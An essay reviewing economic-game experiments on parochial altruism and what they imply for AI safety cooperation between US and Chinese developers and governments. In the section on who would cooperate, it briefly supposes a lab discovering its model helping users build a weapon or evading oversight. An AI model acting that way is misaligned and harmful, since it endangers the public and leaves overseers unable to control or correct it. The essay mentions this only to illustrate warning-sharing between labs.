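# Parochial altruism and whether AI developers in rival national blocs can keep up safety cooperation

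## The experiments and the question they raise for AI

Parochial altruism is people's tendency to make sacrifices for members of their own group while being indifferent or hostile to everyone else. Psychologists and economists study it mostly in laboratory experiments with small sums of money. It matters for AI because many of the most capable developers are in two rival countries, the United States and China, and someone would have to enforce any safety standard that both countries accepted.

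Suppose an American developer skips a safety test that it had promised to run, and criminals use the resulting model to shut down a hospital. Washington could fine the company. Beijing could bar its products or stop sharing safety information with American labs. Either government would have to give something up to act. Would Washington still act if the hospital were in Chengdu, or Beijing if it were in Chicago? The same questions arise if the developer is Chinese. If each government's response depends on whose citizens were harmed, just as observers in Papua New Guinea protected victims from their own group more than other victims, a common standard might be enforced well within each country but very little between them.

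### Three games

Experimenters reduce problems like this one to games with money at stake, giving up some realism. Everett, Faber and colleagues (2015) explain in *Economic games and social neuroscience methods can help elucidate the psychology* that these games are useful because the selfish move is usually obvious and pays best, so a player who does something else presumably has another motive.

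In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate. Fehr and Fischbacher (2004), in *Third-party punishment and social norms*, gave each player 10 points to keep or hand over, and tripled whatever a player handed over. Each player ends with 30 points if both give and 10 if both keep. If only one gives, the giver ends with nothing and the keeper with 40. Keeping earns a player 10 points more than giving, whatever the other does. Two developers deciding whether to delay a release for testing are in roughly this position if each would lose customers by waiting alone and both would suffer from an accident.

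The prisoner's dilemma is a special case of the public goods game, with two players and two moves (Fehr and Fischbacher, *Social norms and human cooperation*). In *Discriminatory punishment undermines the enforcement of group cooperation*, Molenmaker, Gross and colleagues (2023) put four people in a group and gave each 20 units. They multiplied whatever the members paid into a common account by 1.6 and split it equally, so 20 units paid in returned 8 to each member. If all four pay in their 20 units, each ends with 32. If one pays nothing, that person ends with 44 and the others with 24. If nobody pays, everyone stays at 20. Published safety research is somewhat similar, because one lab bears the cost and all labs can use the result.

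In Fehr and Fischbacher's third-party punishment experiment, an onlooker had 40 points, lost nothing through the players' choices, and could spend one point to take three away from either player. A selfish onlooker would never punish, but 11 of 24 punished a player who had kept the money while the partner gave. The average fine across all 24 onlookers was about 10 points, which equalled the defector's gain. When both players had defected, the average fine fell below 2 points, so defecting still left a player better off. The onlookers therefore cared much more about the exploitation of a cooperator than about mutual defection. If governments behave similarly, few will enforce a rule that both blocs are already breaking.

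In a related experiment by Fehr and Fischbacher, one person divided money with another, and recipients of a stingy share punished the divider about twice as hard as uninvolved people did. A government may well enforce rules less strongly when its own citizens weren't harmed, even without group bias.

### Groups with a history and groups without one

An ingroup is a group a person belongs to, and an outgroup is any other group. To that person, members of an ingroup are insiders and members of an outgroup are outsiders. Everyone has several ingroups and outgroups. For example, an engineer in Shanghai is an outsider to an American engineer by nationality but an insider by profession.

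Experimenters can recruit people from natural groups, which existed before the study, such as nations, political parties or a football club's supporters. They can also create minimal groups, assigning people by a coin toss or their taste in paintings, so that the groups have no history. The psychologist Henri Tajfel made this method famous with *Experiments in Intergroup Discrimination* (1970), a Scientific American article in which he argued that dividing people into groups is enough to cause discrimination.

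Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup (2025), in *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*, found some favouritism in every country. They sorted 1,850 people into groups by their choices in a colour identification task. The odds of a generous choice were more than four times as high when the other player was an insider. The groups were not quite minimal, though, because each participant competed against an outsider for a bonus before the main task. The experimenters added this step to make the groups matter more, and it may account for some of the effect.

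On average, nationality seems to divide people less sharply than a colour task does, though one might expect the opposite. Lane (2016), in *Discrimination in the laboratory*, pooled 441 results from 77 studies and found significant discrimination between groups in only about a third of cases. Discrimination was stronger between artificial laboratory groups than between nationalities or ethnic groups, and strongest between socially or geographically distinct groups. Barr, Lane and Nosenzo (2017) compared laboratory groups with nationalities directly and also found more discrimination between the laboratory groups. Their explanation is that people think it less appropriate to discriminate by nationality than by a trivial laboratory label, and behave accordingly.

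This is less reassuring about AI than it looks, because a trade official's job is to favor compatriots, whereas a student dividing money may feel that doing so is bad manners.

People also vary widely around the average. *The nasty neighbor effect in humans* (2024) reanalyses data on 18,411 people from 42 societies, in which 48% cooperated more with compatriots than with foreigners and strangers, 32% did the reverse and 20% treated them all alike. Some of the reversals are probably noise in individual choices, but the figures are hard to reconcile with a universal instinct to favour one's own group.

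### Favouring, ignoring, harming and punishing

Writers on parochial altruism often fail to distinguish several kinds of conduct that would do very different damage to a safety agreement. Favouring insiders means giving them more than outsiders get, as when an American lab warns other American labs of a dangerous flaw on Monday and Chinese labs on Friday. Ignoring outsiders means giving their welfare no weight, in which case the American lab never tells the Chinese labs about the flaw. Harming outsiders means giving up something of one's own to make them worse off, for example by planting false data where a rival will train on it. Punishing outsiders means making them worse off because of something they did, for example by cutting off a foreign developer's chips after it broke a testing agreement.

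Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025), in *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict*, put most of this into a formula for how much a person values an outcome:

u = x + α·xᵢ + γ·xₒ

Here x is the person's own payoff, xᵢ is an insider's and xₒ is an outsider's, while α and γ are the weights the person gives to the insider's and outsider's payoffs. Someone with γ below α favours insiders. If γ is zero, the person is indifferent to outsiders' payoffs, and if it is negative, the person prefers that outsiders lose. Suppose α is 0.5. If γ is 0.1, the person values ten dollars for an insider as much as five of their own and ten dollars for an outsider as much as one, so they favour insiders without wishing outsiders harm. If γ is −0.2, the same person would pay up to two dollars to make an outsider lose ten.

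The formula leaves out punishment for a breach. The weight γ depends on who the outsider is, whereas punishment for a breach depends on what the outsider did. One way to tell them apart is to check whether outsiders who kept the rule also get extra punishment. Molenmaker and colleagues could do this because some of their groups mixed students from two academic fields. Members punished someone from the other field in 20.2% of cases and someone from their own field in 17.7%, and the gap did not depend on whether the target had paid into the common account. The gap of 2.5 percentage points is small, and most punishment still went to people who had held back, but in those extra cases members were using a tool meant for enforcement to harm outsiders.

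Outright harm is probably the less common form of hostility. Everett and colleagues conclude from earlier work that hostility to outsiders typically takes the form of not helping them. Weisel (2015), in *Negative and positive externalities in intergroup conflict*, found that people were less inclined to harm an outgroup once they had been given the chance to help it. But in Cacault and colleagues' *Do we harm others even if we don't need to?* (2015), as summarised in Rusch, Böhm and Herrmann's *Parochial Altruism* (2016), players chose to benefit their own group by harming a defenceless outgroup even when they could have had the same benefit harmlessly.

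A further complication is that a player who defects against an outsider may care less about outsiders, or may simply expect the outsider to defect. Everett and colleagues call the first motive a preference and the second a belief, and they recommend economic games partly because researchers can separate the two by making small changes to the rules. The distinction matters for a treaty because inspection reports showing that the other side keeps its word can change beliefs but do little to change preferences.

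### Behaviour or inheritance

The term "parochial altruism" has two senses. The first describes observable behaviour, whatever its origin. Cacault and colleagues, who admit that the term is a catch-all, use it for a set of behaviours and rules of thumb. The second is the evolutionary hypothesis that generosity within groups and aggression between them evolved together, because more cooperative groups were more likely to survive a violent prehistory. Rusch and colleagues trace this hypothesis back to Darwin, and the economists Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles formalised it in a 2007 model. Their simulated populations alternate between peaceful periods, when tolerant people who make no sacrifices for the group are most common, and warlike periods, when parochial altruists are most common.

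The hypothesis is weakly supported as a claim about genes. It depends on particular assumptions about how frequent and brutal ancestral conflicts were, and Rusch and colleagues judged the evidence for those assumptions mixed. In 2025, Böhm and colleagues wrote that most scholars find the biological version implausible. They set out to test a cultural version instead, in which preferences shift within a lifetime or over a few generations.

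Generosity and parochialism do not reliably go together. Böhm and colleagues tested German students, German football fans and American party supporters, and found that the more generous people tended to treat groups more equally. Mosleh, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *Prosociality in the economic Dictator Game is associated with less parochialism*, found a weak association in the same direction among 4,846 online workers randomly assigned to a yellow or a purple team. But Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup found that their generous participants discriminated more. The studies measured both traits differently, which may explain the conflicting results, but nobody has shown that it does.

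Whether or not the evolutionary claim is true, AI negotiators need to know how people behave and what changes their behavior. Böhm and colleagues have a suggestive result on this. They asked Americans about several pairs of groups, such as Republicans and Democrats or meat-eaters and non-meat-eaters. The same person was slightly less even-handed in the pairing they saw as most in conflict than in the pairing they saw as least in conflict. If this also applies to nations, bias between Americans and Chinese will change with the tension between their countries, and negotiators should not treat it as constant.

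### Who would have to cooperate, and on what

In AI the players are mostly organisations. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, train the models and decide when to release them. Governments can license, fine or subsidise those companies, restrict chip exports, and talk to each other about AI, as Washington and Beijing have done. Safety institutes, which are public bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, test models for dangerous abilities and develop the methods for doing so. Scientists publish and meet across borders, and many have trained or worked in the other country. A bloc is a government and the developers under its jurisdiction.

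The experiments gave individual students 10 points to spend, and it is not obvious that their behaviour scales up to actors like these. It may get worse in groups, which tend to play the prisoner's dilemma more competitively than individuals do. Rusch and colleagues report an experiment in which accountability for individual choices widened that difference. This could matter for diplomats, who are accountable to their governments for nearly everything they offer.

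Safety cooperation means joint restraint or exchange that lowers the risk from AI, and much of it would be routine. A lab that discovers its model helping users to build a weapon, or evading oversight, could alert foreign labs whose models may do the same. Sending the alert takes little effort, but it embarrasses the sender and helps a competitor. Institutes could share testing methods, so that passing a test means the same thing in both countries. They would have little temptation to cheat, though a good test for a dangerous ability can also reveal how to build it. Agreed limits, such as a promise not to release models above some level of risk, come closest to the prisoner's dilemma, because a side that secretly ignores the limit gains an advantage.

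A government can compel its own developers to keep such promises, but no authority stands above the two blocs' governments. Each can punish the other only at some loss to itself, for instance by giving up chip sales or losing access to the other side's warnings.

Informed people disagree about whether cooperation could last under those conditions. Some expect group bias to split it along bloc lines, so that standards hold within each bloc but not between them. Others think people turn on outsiders mainly when they expect harm from them, so hostility between the blocs would rise and fall with the threat each perceives. A third group thinks group feeling matters little, and that governments and companies will keep an agreement if it is in their interest and they can verify that the other side is keeping it too.

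## The view that cooperation will hold within blocs and fail between them

People who expect AI safety cooperation to split along bloc lines can start from the premise that people, on average, help compatriots a little more than foreigners and get angrier about an offence when the victim is one of their own. If compliance with a safety standard and punishment of breaches are both weaker between blocs than within them, cooperation could split this way even if Americans and Chinese do not hate each other.

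### Punishment in Papua New Guinea

In 2006, the economists Helen Bernhard, Urs Fischbacher and Ernst Fehr published an experiment on punishment. They recruited members of two indigenous groups in Papua New Guinea, the Wolimbka and the Ngenika, who were not enemies. Each game had three players. A divider received 10 kina, about a good day's wage according to *Beware of the Others?*, a blog article on the experiment. The divider could give any whole number of kina to a recipient, who started with nothing. An observer received 5 kina and could spend up to 2 of them to punish the divider, who lost 3 kina for each one spent.

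If the divider gave nothing and the observer punished as hard as the rules allowed, the divider went home with 4 kina, the observer with 3 and the recipient with nothing. Punishing cost the observer a fifth of a day's wage and left the recipient no better off.

Players knew which group the others belonged to but never learned who they were. Each observer chose a response to each of the eleven possible gifts, from 0 to 10 kina, before finding out what the divider had given. Many participants had little or no schooling, so Bernhard explained the rules with coins and cups. Anyone who failed a test on the rules went home with a fee for turning up.

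In some games all three players came from one group, and in the rest one player came from a different group. The table lists the four combinations from the observer's point of view, starting with the one in which observers punished most. Its last column gives a parallel case from AI, with the American government as the observer.

| Offender | Victim | Spending on punishment | AI parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
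| Outsider | Insider | Highest | A Chinese developer's model harms Americans |
| Insider | Insider | High | An American developer's model harms Americans |
| Insider | Outsider | Much lower | An American developer's model harms people in China |
| Outsider | Outsider | Much lower | A Chinese developer's model harms people in China |

In every combination, observers punished stingier divisions harder, so they applied the sharing norm to outsiders to some extent. But they protected insider victims much more than outsider victims, whichever group the offender came from. When the victim was an insider, they also punished outsider offenders harder than insider offenders.

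Dividers correctly expected leniency from observers in their own group, and they broke the sharing norm more often when the observer was one of them. By analogy, an American or Chinese developer would take more risks with people in the other country if it expected only its own government to judge it.

Bernhard, Fischbacher and Fehr also estimated how much dividers would have given if they had expected no punishment. They would have given 57% of the average gift when the recipient belonged to their own group, but only 20% when the recipient belonged to a different one. Most of the sharing between groups therefore depended on the threat of punishment, which is probably the experiment's most worrying result for anyone drafting an international agreement. If this pattern carries over to such agreements, a rule that protects foreigners needs more enforcement than a rule that protects compatriots.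 The offending company's own government is best placed to provide that enforcement, but it is also inclined to be lenient. The victims' government would punish the foreign company more harshly than a domestic one for the same offence, and the company's government could easily mistake that for hostility.

This evidence comes from two small communities. Fehr suggested in *In-Group Altruism* (2006), a Science Update radio programme, that the tendency probably carries over to modern societies. Most experiments with the same basic design have also found that people punish most harshly when an outsider harms an insider, according to *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour*. Results from other designs are less consistent. In the public goods game in *The effect of punishment on cooperation in a multilevel public goods game*, people punished insiders and outsiders at comparable levels.

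### Compatriots and foreigners in 42 countries

The Wolimbka and the Ngenika are clans, whereas a bloc is built around a nation. Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021) ran a much larger experiment on nationality, reported in *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*. In December 2018 they had 18,411 people in 42 countries play a prisoner's dilemma online. Each person played 12 rounds, each with a new partner, and did not learn what the partner did. In each round, participants had 10 units and could give any number of them to the partner, who received double. If both gave everything, each ended with 20, and if both kept everything, each ended with 10. The partner was a compatriot in four rounds, a foreigner from a named country in four, and a person of unstated nationality in four.

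Participants gave away 41% of their units on average, and they gave more to compatriots than to others. The gap was statistically significant in 39 countries and in the same direction in the remaining three. Romano and colleagues measure it with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual choices. It was 0.22 overall, 0.23 in the United States and 0.38 in China, one of the highest figures in the study. Most participants played for imaginary money, but the researchers paid some participants in Brazil, India and Poland real money and found no difference between paid and unpaid participants.

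If choices in the main experiment varied about as much as in a pilot study, where the spread was about 3.4 units, a d of 0.22 means that compatriots would have received about 4.6 units out of 10 and everyone else about 3.9. Foreigners would still have got more than four-fifths of what compatriots got. The gap is typical for this kind of research. Romano and colleagues report that Balliet, Wu and De Dreu's 2014 meta-analysis, which pooled 212 earlier experiments, found a d of 0.27 when the same people faced both insiders and outsiders.

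The experiment supports a prediction that cooperation will be somewhat weaker between nations than within them, but not that it will fail. Romano and colleagues reply that even small effects can have large consequences for a society as they accumulate. That is plausible, but it concerns what happens over many dealings, and their participants never met the same partner twice.

In half of the rounds, the researchers told participants that their choices would appear on a website. People then gave slightly more to everybody, and compatriots kept their advantage. Someone who holds the bloc view could conclude that making labs publish their safety records would improve behaviour generally but leave foreigners at the same disadvantage. However, this was a weak test of publicity. Each choice appeared under a nickname made of two letters and two digits, so nobody's reputation was at risk, whereas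 a company named in a report on broken promises has more to lose.

Romano and colleagues also found that national parochialism was independent of cultural distance, meaning that two culturally distant countries tend to be about equally parochial. This comparison between countries doesn't show whether Americans, for example, treat Canadians and Kenyans alike, because each country's figure combines its people's choices about all kinds of foreigners.

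A general preference for compatriots can't explain why the United States would cooperate with Britain and not with China. Americans and Britons are foreigners to each other too, yet their governments have shared intelligence for decades. Supporters of the bloc view therefore have to add that rivalry makes the preference stronger. An experiment that averages over all foreigners can't test that claim, which leaves a serious gap in the evidence for the bloc view.

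The data also lack the pairing that matters most here, Americans with partners from mainland China. *Political ideology, cooperation and national parochialism across 42 nations* (Romano, Sutter and colleagues, 2021), a companion paper on the same data, lists the 16 countries from which foreign partners could come. The United States and Hong Kong are among them, but mainland China is not. Only some Chinese participants faced an American partner, so China's figure of 0.38 is not a measure of how Chinese people treat Americans, and the American figure of 0.23 involves no partners from mainland China.

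The researchers conclude that the gap reflects a wish to favour compatriots more than a wish to hurt foreigners. They base this on a comparison between foreigners and partners of unstated nationality. They concede that a prisoner's dilemma is a poor test for hostility, because the worst a player can do is give nothing.

### Paying to hurt another group

Cacault and colleagues gave players something worse to do. In *Do we harm others even if we don't need to?*, they put students in Lausanne into groups of three, dressed each group in coloured shirts and had everyone play six rounds with 30 units to spend. Members of some groups could keep their units or put them into any of three projects:

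- Project A doubled each unit and split the result among the three members. The experimenters paid for the extra unit.
- Project B gave the group exactly the same return, but the extra unit came out of another group's earnings.
- Project C destroyed the unit, along with one unit belonging to the other group.

The other group could not strike back and had done nothing to deserve harm, so neither fear nor revenge was a reason to choose B or C. For each unit a member put into A or B, all three members of the group, including the giver, received two-thirds of a unit. Anyone who only wanted to help the group therefore had no reason to prefer B to A.

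Players kept some of their units and, on average, put about 9 into A, 5 into B and only 1 into C, which harmed the other group without helping their own. Between 30% and 40% of what they gave up went to projects that hurt the other group. Some of them may not have cared where the extra unit came from, so the experimenters asked players afterwards for their reasons. Of the 33 people who had used B, 12 said they wanted to benefit their group and harm the other one, and another 5 said they just wanted to harm the other group. Six had thought B was the safest or most profitable choice.

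The opportunity to do harm also seems to have kept members of the same group cooperating. Players who had all three projects gave up 21% more than players in ordinary groups, who had only project A. This difference falls just short of statistical significance over all six rounds (p = 0.065), but it is clear in the last three, when giving in the ordinary groups was falling.

In the Papua New Guinea experiment, observers protected their own group and were less interested in everyone else, but in Lausanne, harming outsiders may have been part of what made people generous to insiders. If AI developers behave like that, American labs would share security research with each other more readily when doing so also set back their Chinese competitors, and cooperation inside each bloc would succeed partly by weakening cooperation between them.

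But the United States and China can both retaliate. In an earlier game in which both groups could do harm, players mostly helped their own side without hurting the other. Cacault and colleagues suspect that fear of retaliation restrained them.

### How generosity and hostility could evolve together

It is odd that anyone would make sacrifices both to help a group and to harm its rivals, since a person who did neither would be better off. *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) uses a simulation to show how the two traits could spread together even though neither would survive alone.

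People in the simulation inherit two traits. They are either altruists or not, and either parochial or tolerant. An altruist gives up 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02, which all 26 members of the group share equally. The altruist's own share is less than 0.001, so altruists do worse than non-altruists in the same group. Parochial people also do worse than tolerant ones, because when two groups meet peacefully, each tolerant person gains 0.001 from every tolerant person on the other side, and parochial people gain nothing.

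War changes the calculation. Parochial people are hostile to other groups, but only altruists will risk their lives for their own, so only people with both traits fight. If fᵢ and fⱼ are the tolerant shares of two groups, the chance that a meeting turns hostile is

h = 1 − fᵢ·fⱼ

Two groups that are each half tolerant have a 75% chance of a hostile meeting. The chance that hostility leads to war equals the difference between the groups' shares of parochial altruists, so evenly matched groups avoid war. If parochial altruists make up 50% of one group and 30% of the other, the chance of war is 20%. If war comes, the stronger group wins 60% of the time and the rest are draws. Either way, 14% of the fighters on both sides die, and after a defeat each surviving member of the losing group has a 50% chance of dying. The winners' children take the empty places.

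A parochial altruist does worse than a tolerant, selfish neighbour in the same group, even counting the benefits of victory. Parochial altruists survive because groups with many of them replace groups with few. Neither altruism nor parochialism spreads far alone, because a tolerant altruist contributes to the public good at a personal loss without helping to win wars, and a parochial person who isn't an altruist gives up the gains from peaceful contact without fighting.

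In *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007), Choi and Bowles start with 20 groups in which everyone is tolerant and selfish, and run the simulation for 50,000 generations. In peaceful periods, 4% of people are parochial altruists and 24% of meetings are hostile. In warlike periods, two-thirds of people are parochial altruists and three-quarters of meetings are hostile. War then kills 3.6% of the population in each generation, less than a third of one estimate for real prehistoric societies, so the model does not depend on an implausibly high death rate. Larger groups and more migration between groups make parochial altruists rarer.

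In Choi and Bowles's model, hostility and group loyalty could sustain each other once both are common, which fits the view that the blocs will drift apart. But even a rapid switch from peace to war in the model takes up to 200 generations, or about 5,000 years, and AI policy changes much faster than that. Choi and Bowles also say they have not shown that people carry genes for these traits, and they add that teaching and upbringing can readily redirect or override parochialism.

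Choi and Bowles also apply the model to Papua New Guinea, with less success. An observer who punished an outsider lost one kina while the outsider's group lost three, so the observer's own group came out relatively ahead. Choi and Bowles offer this as part of the explanation for the harsh treatment of outsiders who cheated insiders. But observers could gain the same advantage by punishing an outsider who had cheated another outsider, and they did so much less. They seem to have cared about the victim as well as their group's relative position. A government that behaved the same way would react strongly when a foreign developer harmed its citizens, but would not use every foreign breach as an excuse to weaken a rival. That would be bad for even-handed enforcement, but much better than permanent economic warfare.

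### From the experiments to the blocs

Romano and colleagues worry that national parochialism will get in the way of public goods that all countries share, such as containing a pandemic or protecting the environment. Preventing AI accidents is a similar kind of good, since a country that makes its models safer protects people elsewhere as well. To get from the experiments to a prediction about the two blocs, though, one has to add several premises that nobody tested in them:

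1. People cooperate more with compatriots than with foreigners. (Supported in 42 countries, although the gap is small and many individuals don't show it.)
2. Observers punish an offence more heavily when the victim is an insider, and offenders expect leniency from their own group. (Supported in Papua New Guinea and, for the most part, in later experiments of the same type.)
3. People treat outsiders fairly mainly when they expect punishment for doing otherwise. (Supported, but only by a statistical estimate from the Papua New Guinea data.)
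4. Officials and executives behave like this when they act for a government or a company. (Added.)
5. The group that counts for them is the nation, and not the company or the profession. (Added.)
6. An agreement between the blocs depends on each government punishing its own developers for harm to the other side's citizens. (Added.)
7. Self-interest, inspections and the threat of retaliation do not make up for the punishment that bias removes. (Added.)
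8. So shared safety standards will hold within each bloc and fail between them.

Romano and colleagues studied private individuals who, unlike officials and executives, decided alone and answered to nobody. Individuals within a country also differed from one another far more than countries did, and better-educated people were slightly less parochial, so a small group of negotiators could differ considerably from their compatriots. If officials favour compatriots because that is their job, the experiments were not needed to predict it.

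Nationality may also not be the group identity that matters inside a bloc. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compete for the same customers and researchers, and their staff may not see one another as insiders. American companies obey American rules largely because courts can fine them, regardless of how their staff feel about other Americans.

This view is hard to test because some of what it predicts would happen even without group bias. If safety standards were working well inside the United States and inside China in ten years' time, but badly between them, the reason could be that each country has courts and regulators and there is nothing comparable above them. A better test would compare how one government treats the same offence when the victims are different. If Washington punished an American developer less for harming people in Chengdu than for harming people in Chicago, that would be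 the bias found in Papua New Guinea. If it also punished the developer less for harm in Chengdu than for the same harm in Manchester, England, that would suggest rivalry was making the bias worse.

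## The view that hostility to outsiders depends on expected threat

Some psychologists hypothesize that people hurt outsiders mainly when they expect those outsiders to hurt their own group. Columbus, Thielmann and colleagues (2023) named this hypothesis in *Parochial reciprocity*. It could explain why Washington trusts London more than Beijing without relying much on group bias. If it is right, hostility between the American and Chinese blocs will rise and fall with the danger each sees in the other, and safety cooperation could last if both felt safe enough.

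Columbus and colleagues think people have good reasons to be selective about whom they attack. An unprovoked attack invites revenge, which can fall on anyone in the attacker's group. Among the Waorani of Ecuador, people were reluctant to live with the fiercest raiders because of the danger of return raids. But when outsiders do pose a threat, attacking them can earn the group a reputation for toughness and deter later attacks, so other members may reward the attackers. On this account, an official's hostility to a rival country should depend partly on whether colleagues and voters would approve of it.

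### A game that separates helping from harming

In many conflicts, the same act helps a person's own group and hurts a rival group, so an observer can't tell which effect the person wanted. An American official who argues for controls on chip exports may want to protect American companies, weaken Chinese ones, or both. An older experiment, the Intergroup Prisoner's Dilemma, has the same problem, because players can only keep their money or put it into a pool that benefits their own group at another group's expense.

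In *“In-Group Love” and “Out-Group Hate” as Motives for Individual Participation in Intergroup Conflict* (2008), Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv added a second pool that helps the player's group without affecting the other group. The result is the Intergroup Prisoner's Dilemma–Maximising Difference game (IPD-MD). In the version Columbus and colleagues used, two groups of three people play once, and each person divides 100 units among three uses. The table shows the effect of one unit in each use.

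| Use of the unit | Player | Each other insider | Each outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Peaceful pool | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Harmful pool | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

Each player ends with 100 units if all six keep everything, and with 150 if all six put everything into the peaceful pool. If all six choose the harmful pool, each group's gains and losses cancel out, and each player is left with only a base payment that kept players out of debt.

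The harmful pool earns a player's group no more than the peaceful one. Someone who uses it therefore wants outsiders to lose, wants to put the group ahead of them, or, like some of the players in Lausanne, doesn't much care which pool the money goes into. Both groups choose at the same time and never meet again, so a player who expects an attack can use the harmful pool to retaliate in advance but not to prevent the attack.

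When the harmful pool was the only one, players gave it about 30% of their money. When both pools were available, they gave it about 6% and gave more in total. These figures come from the summary in *“Ingroup love” and “outgroup hate” in intergroup conflict between natural groups* (Weisel and Böhm, 2015). Weisel and Böhm wondered whether the players had been so peaceful because their groups had no history. They recruited 395 fans of four German football clubs, including the bitter local rivals Borussia Dortmund and Schalke 04, and asked each to decide what to do with 40 euros, although only six received real money.

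In the IPD-MD game, 23% of the fans chose the harmful pool, a much larger share than in the earlier experiments, and 56% chose the peaceful one. But fans who faced their club's arch-rivals were no more likely to choose harm than fans who faced other supporters of their own club. This counts against the view that rivalry strengthens group bias, which predicts that Dortmund fans would choose harm most often against Schalke fans. It also counts against the threat hypothesis if Dortmund fans expected the worst from Schalke fans, but Weisel and Böhm didn't ask them what they expected.

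The researchers repeated the experiment with 1,550 German students who supported mainstream political parties, and again rivalry alone did not increase harm. But when students faced supporters of the far-right National Democratic Party, whom they saw as morally opposed to them, about half of those who gave anything up chose the harmful pool. American and Chinese politicians often describe their countries' rivalry as a contest between political systems. If their citizens come to see it as a moral conflict, the football fans' restraint may not predict how those citizens would behave.

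### Democrats facing Republicans

Columbus and colleagues recruited 973 American Democrats online, with Republicans as the outgroup. On the first day, the participants chose repeatedly between money for themselves and money for a fellow Democrat or a Republican, which measured how much they cared about each. On the second day, they guessed how members of each party would divide their 100 units and then divided their own.

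The Republicans knew that any harm they chose had only a 50% chance of taking effect. Each Democrat made two decisions, one in case the harm would take effect and one in case it would not. Republican intentions were the same in both cases, so the experiment isolates the effect of actual danger.

Democrats put 22.5 units into the pool that harmed Republicans when Republicans could hurt them, and 16.6 when Republicans could not. They gave about the same total in both cases, so under threat they mostly moved units from the peaceful pool to the harmful one.

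Democrats who cared more about fellow Democrats also tended to care more about Republicans (a correlation of 0.52, where 1 is a perfect match), and their concern for fellow Democrats did not predict harm. This is evidence against the idea, central to Choi and Bowles's model, that self-sacrifice for a group and hostility to outsiders occur together.

The next table shows how much harm Columbus and colleagues' statistical model predicts for participants one standard deviation (a typical distance) below or above the average on each measure.

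| Measure | Harm if low | Harm if high |
|---|---|---|
| Expected fellow Democrats to harm Republicans | 12.5 | 26.6 |
| Expected Republicans to harm Democrats | 17.8 | 21.3 |
| Cared about Republicans | 22.3 | 16.7 |
| Cared about fellow Democrats | 18.9 | 20.2 |

The difference in the last row could be due to chance. Beliefs about what others would do explained 19% of the variation in harm, compared with 5% for preferences. Columbus and colleagues conclude that their hypothesis explains harm better than group feeling does.

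The 19% overstates the support for the threat hypothesis, though, because most of it seems to come from what Democrats expected of one another. Their expectations about Republicans made a difference of 3.4 units, while how much they cared about Republicans made a difference of 5.7. Even when the danger was real, expectations about Republicans made a difference of only about 5 units. Dislike and fear therefore look about equally important here, and both look less important than the behaviour people expected from their own side.

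Columbus and colleagues suggest that people may have been conforming, or may have expected insiders to approve of harm to a threatening outgroup. Alternatively, people who had already decided to harm Republicans may have assumed that others would do the same. The researchers measured these beliefs but didn't try to change them, so they can't tell whether the beliefs or the decisions came first.

The experiment was also limited to one party's supporters, and the groups met only once, so nobody could build the reputation for toughness that is supposed to make retaliation worthwhile. Columbus and colleagues think beliefs would matter more if groups met repeatedly, which is plausible, but their experiment didn't test this.

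### Harm that no threat explains

Removing the threat reduced harm by only about a quarter. Democrats who were in no danger still put 30% of what they gave up toward hurting Republicans, much like the players in Lausanne who faced a defenceless group.

By contrast, an earlier experiment by Böhm, Rusch and Gürerk (2015), *What Makes People Go to War?*, found "full peace" when the researchers removed the threat from the other group. It also found that the wish to protect one's group motivates both retaliation and pre-emptive attacks on outsiders who have not yet done anything.

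Columbus and colleagues point out that the harmless group in the earlier experiment made no decision, whereas the Republicans in their own study still chose whether to do harm, even though the harm was not carried out. If the Democrats were responding to ill will, those who expected the most of it should have done the most harm. In the no-threat condition, they did hardly more than those who expected little (17.5 units against 15.7), and the difference could be chance. Some of the remaining harm probably reflects dislike. Some may reflect carelessness, since a unit was worth five cents and only about a tenth of the participants were paid for their choices in this game.

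More recent work again supports a link between altruism and harm. In 2025, Böhm and colleagues published five studies with 1,121 participants. They measured parochialism by having people divide money between an insider and an outsider, with nothing at stake for themselves. Older measures compared how much people would give up for insiders and for outsiders, so a completely selfish person, who gives nothing to either, looks unbiased.

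In one of the five studies, 425 Democrats and Republicans played the IPD-MD game. Altruism toward one's own party and parochialism both predicted harm to the other party, but together they explained only 4% of the variation in harm, compared with 21% of the variation in peaceful giving. Böhm and colleagues didn't ask what participants expected others to do. Until someone measures those beliefs and both preferences in one experiment, it will be hard to say which of the two papers is right about altruism.

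Another of the studies took place among the Nyangatom, who live in Ethiopia near Kenya and South Sudan and regularly fight neighbouring groups, often with deaths. Near the border, 54% of participants reported involvement in violent conflict in the previous six months, compared with 16% of those living several days' walk away. The people near the border were more generous to other Nyangatom but no more parochial. If hostility follows danger, they should have been more biased against a hostile neighbouring group. Across both places, 100 of 111 people fell into a category that Böhm and colleagues call weakly parochial, which roughly means looking after insiders without actively trying to hurt outsiders.

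Böhm and colleagues suggest that people far from the border may see the conflict as just as intense as people near it do. This would fit their finding that Americans were slightly less even-handed between groups they saw as in sharp conflict, but the explanation is post hoc. If it is correct, a Chinese regulator who has never dealt with an American lab could be as wary as one who has caught a lab breaking its word.

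Perceived economic need, as well as expected threat, may change how people behave towards outsiders. *Perceived inequality and variability in the expression of parochial altruism* (Ross and Pisor, 2025) studied two Colombian communities with Afrocolombian and Emberá residents. Parochial altruism varied considerably between the communities and between individuals. Where it occurred, it appeared to follow beliefs about which group was in greater economic need.

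### Striking first

Pre-emptive harm makes more sense when it prevents an attack. Jing, Gries and colleagues (2017) tested this in *War or Peace?* with 115 American, 106 Chinese and 99 Japanese students. Two players could each click a red button within 30 seconds. In the American version, each received 14 dollars if neither clicked. If anyone clicked, the first to click received 12 dollars and the other received nothing, with no chance to retaliate.

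A player who cares only about money and is certain that the other will not click should wait. Suppose instead that the player thinks the other will click with probability p, and that if both click, each is equally likely to be first. Waiting is then worth 14(1 − p) dollars on average and clicking is worth 12(1 − p) + 6p, so clicking pays better once p is above 1/4. A modest amount of distrust is therefore enough to cause an attack, even if neither player wants to hurt the other.

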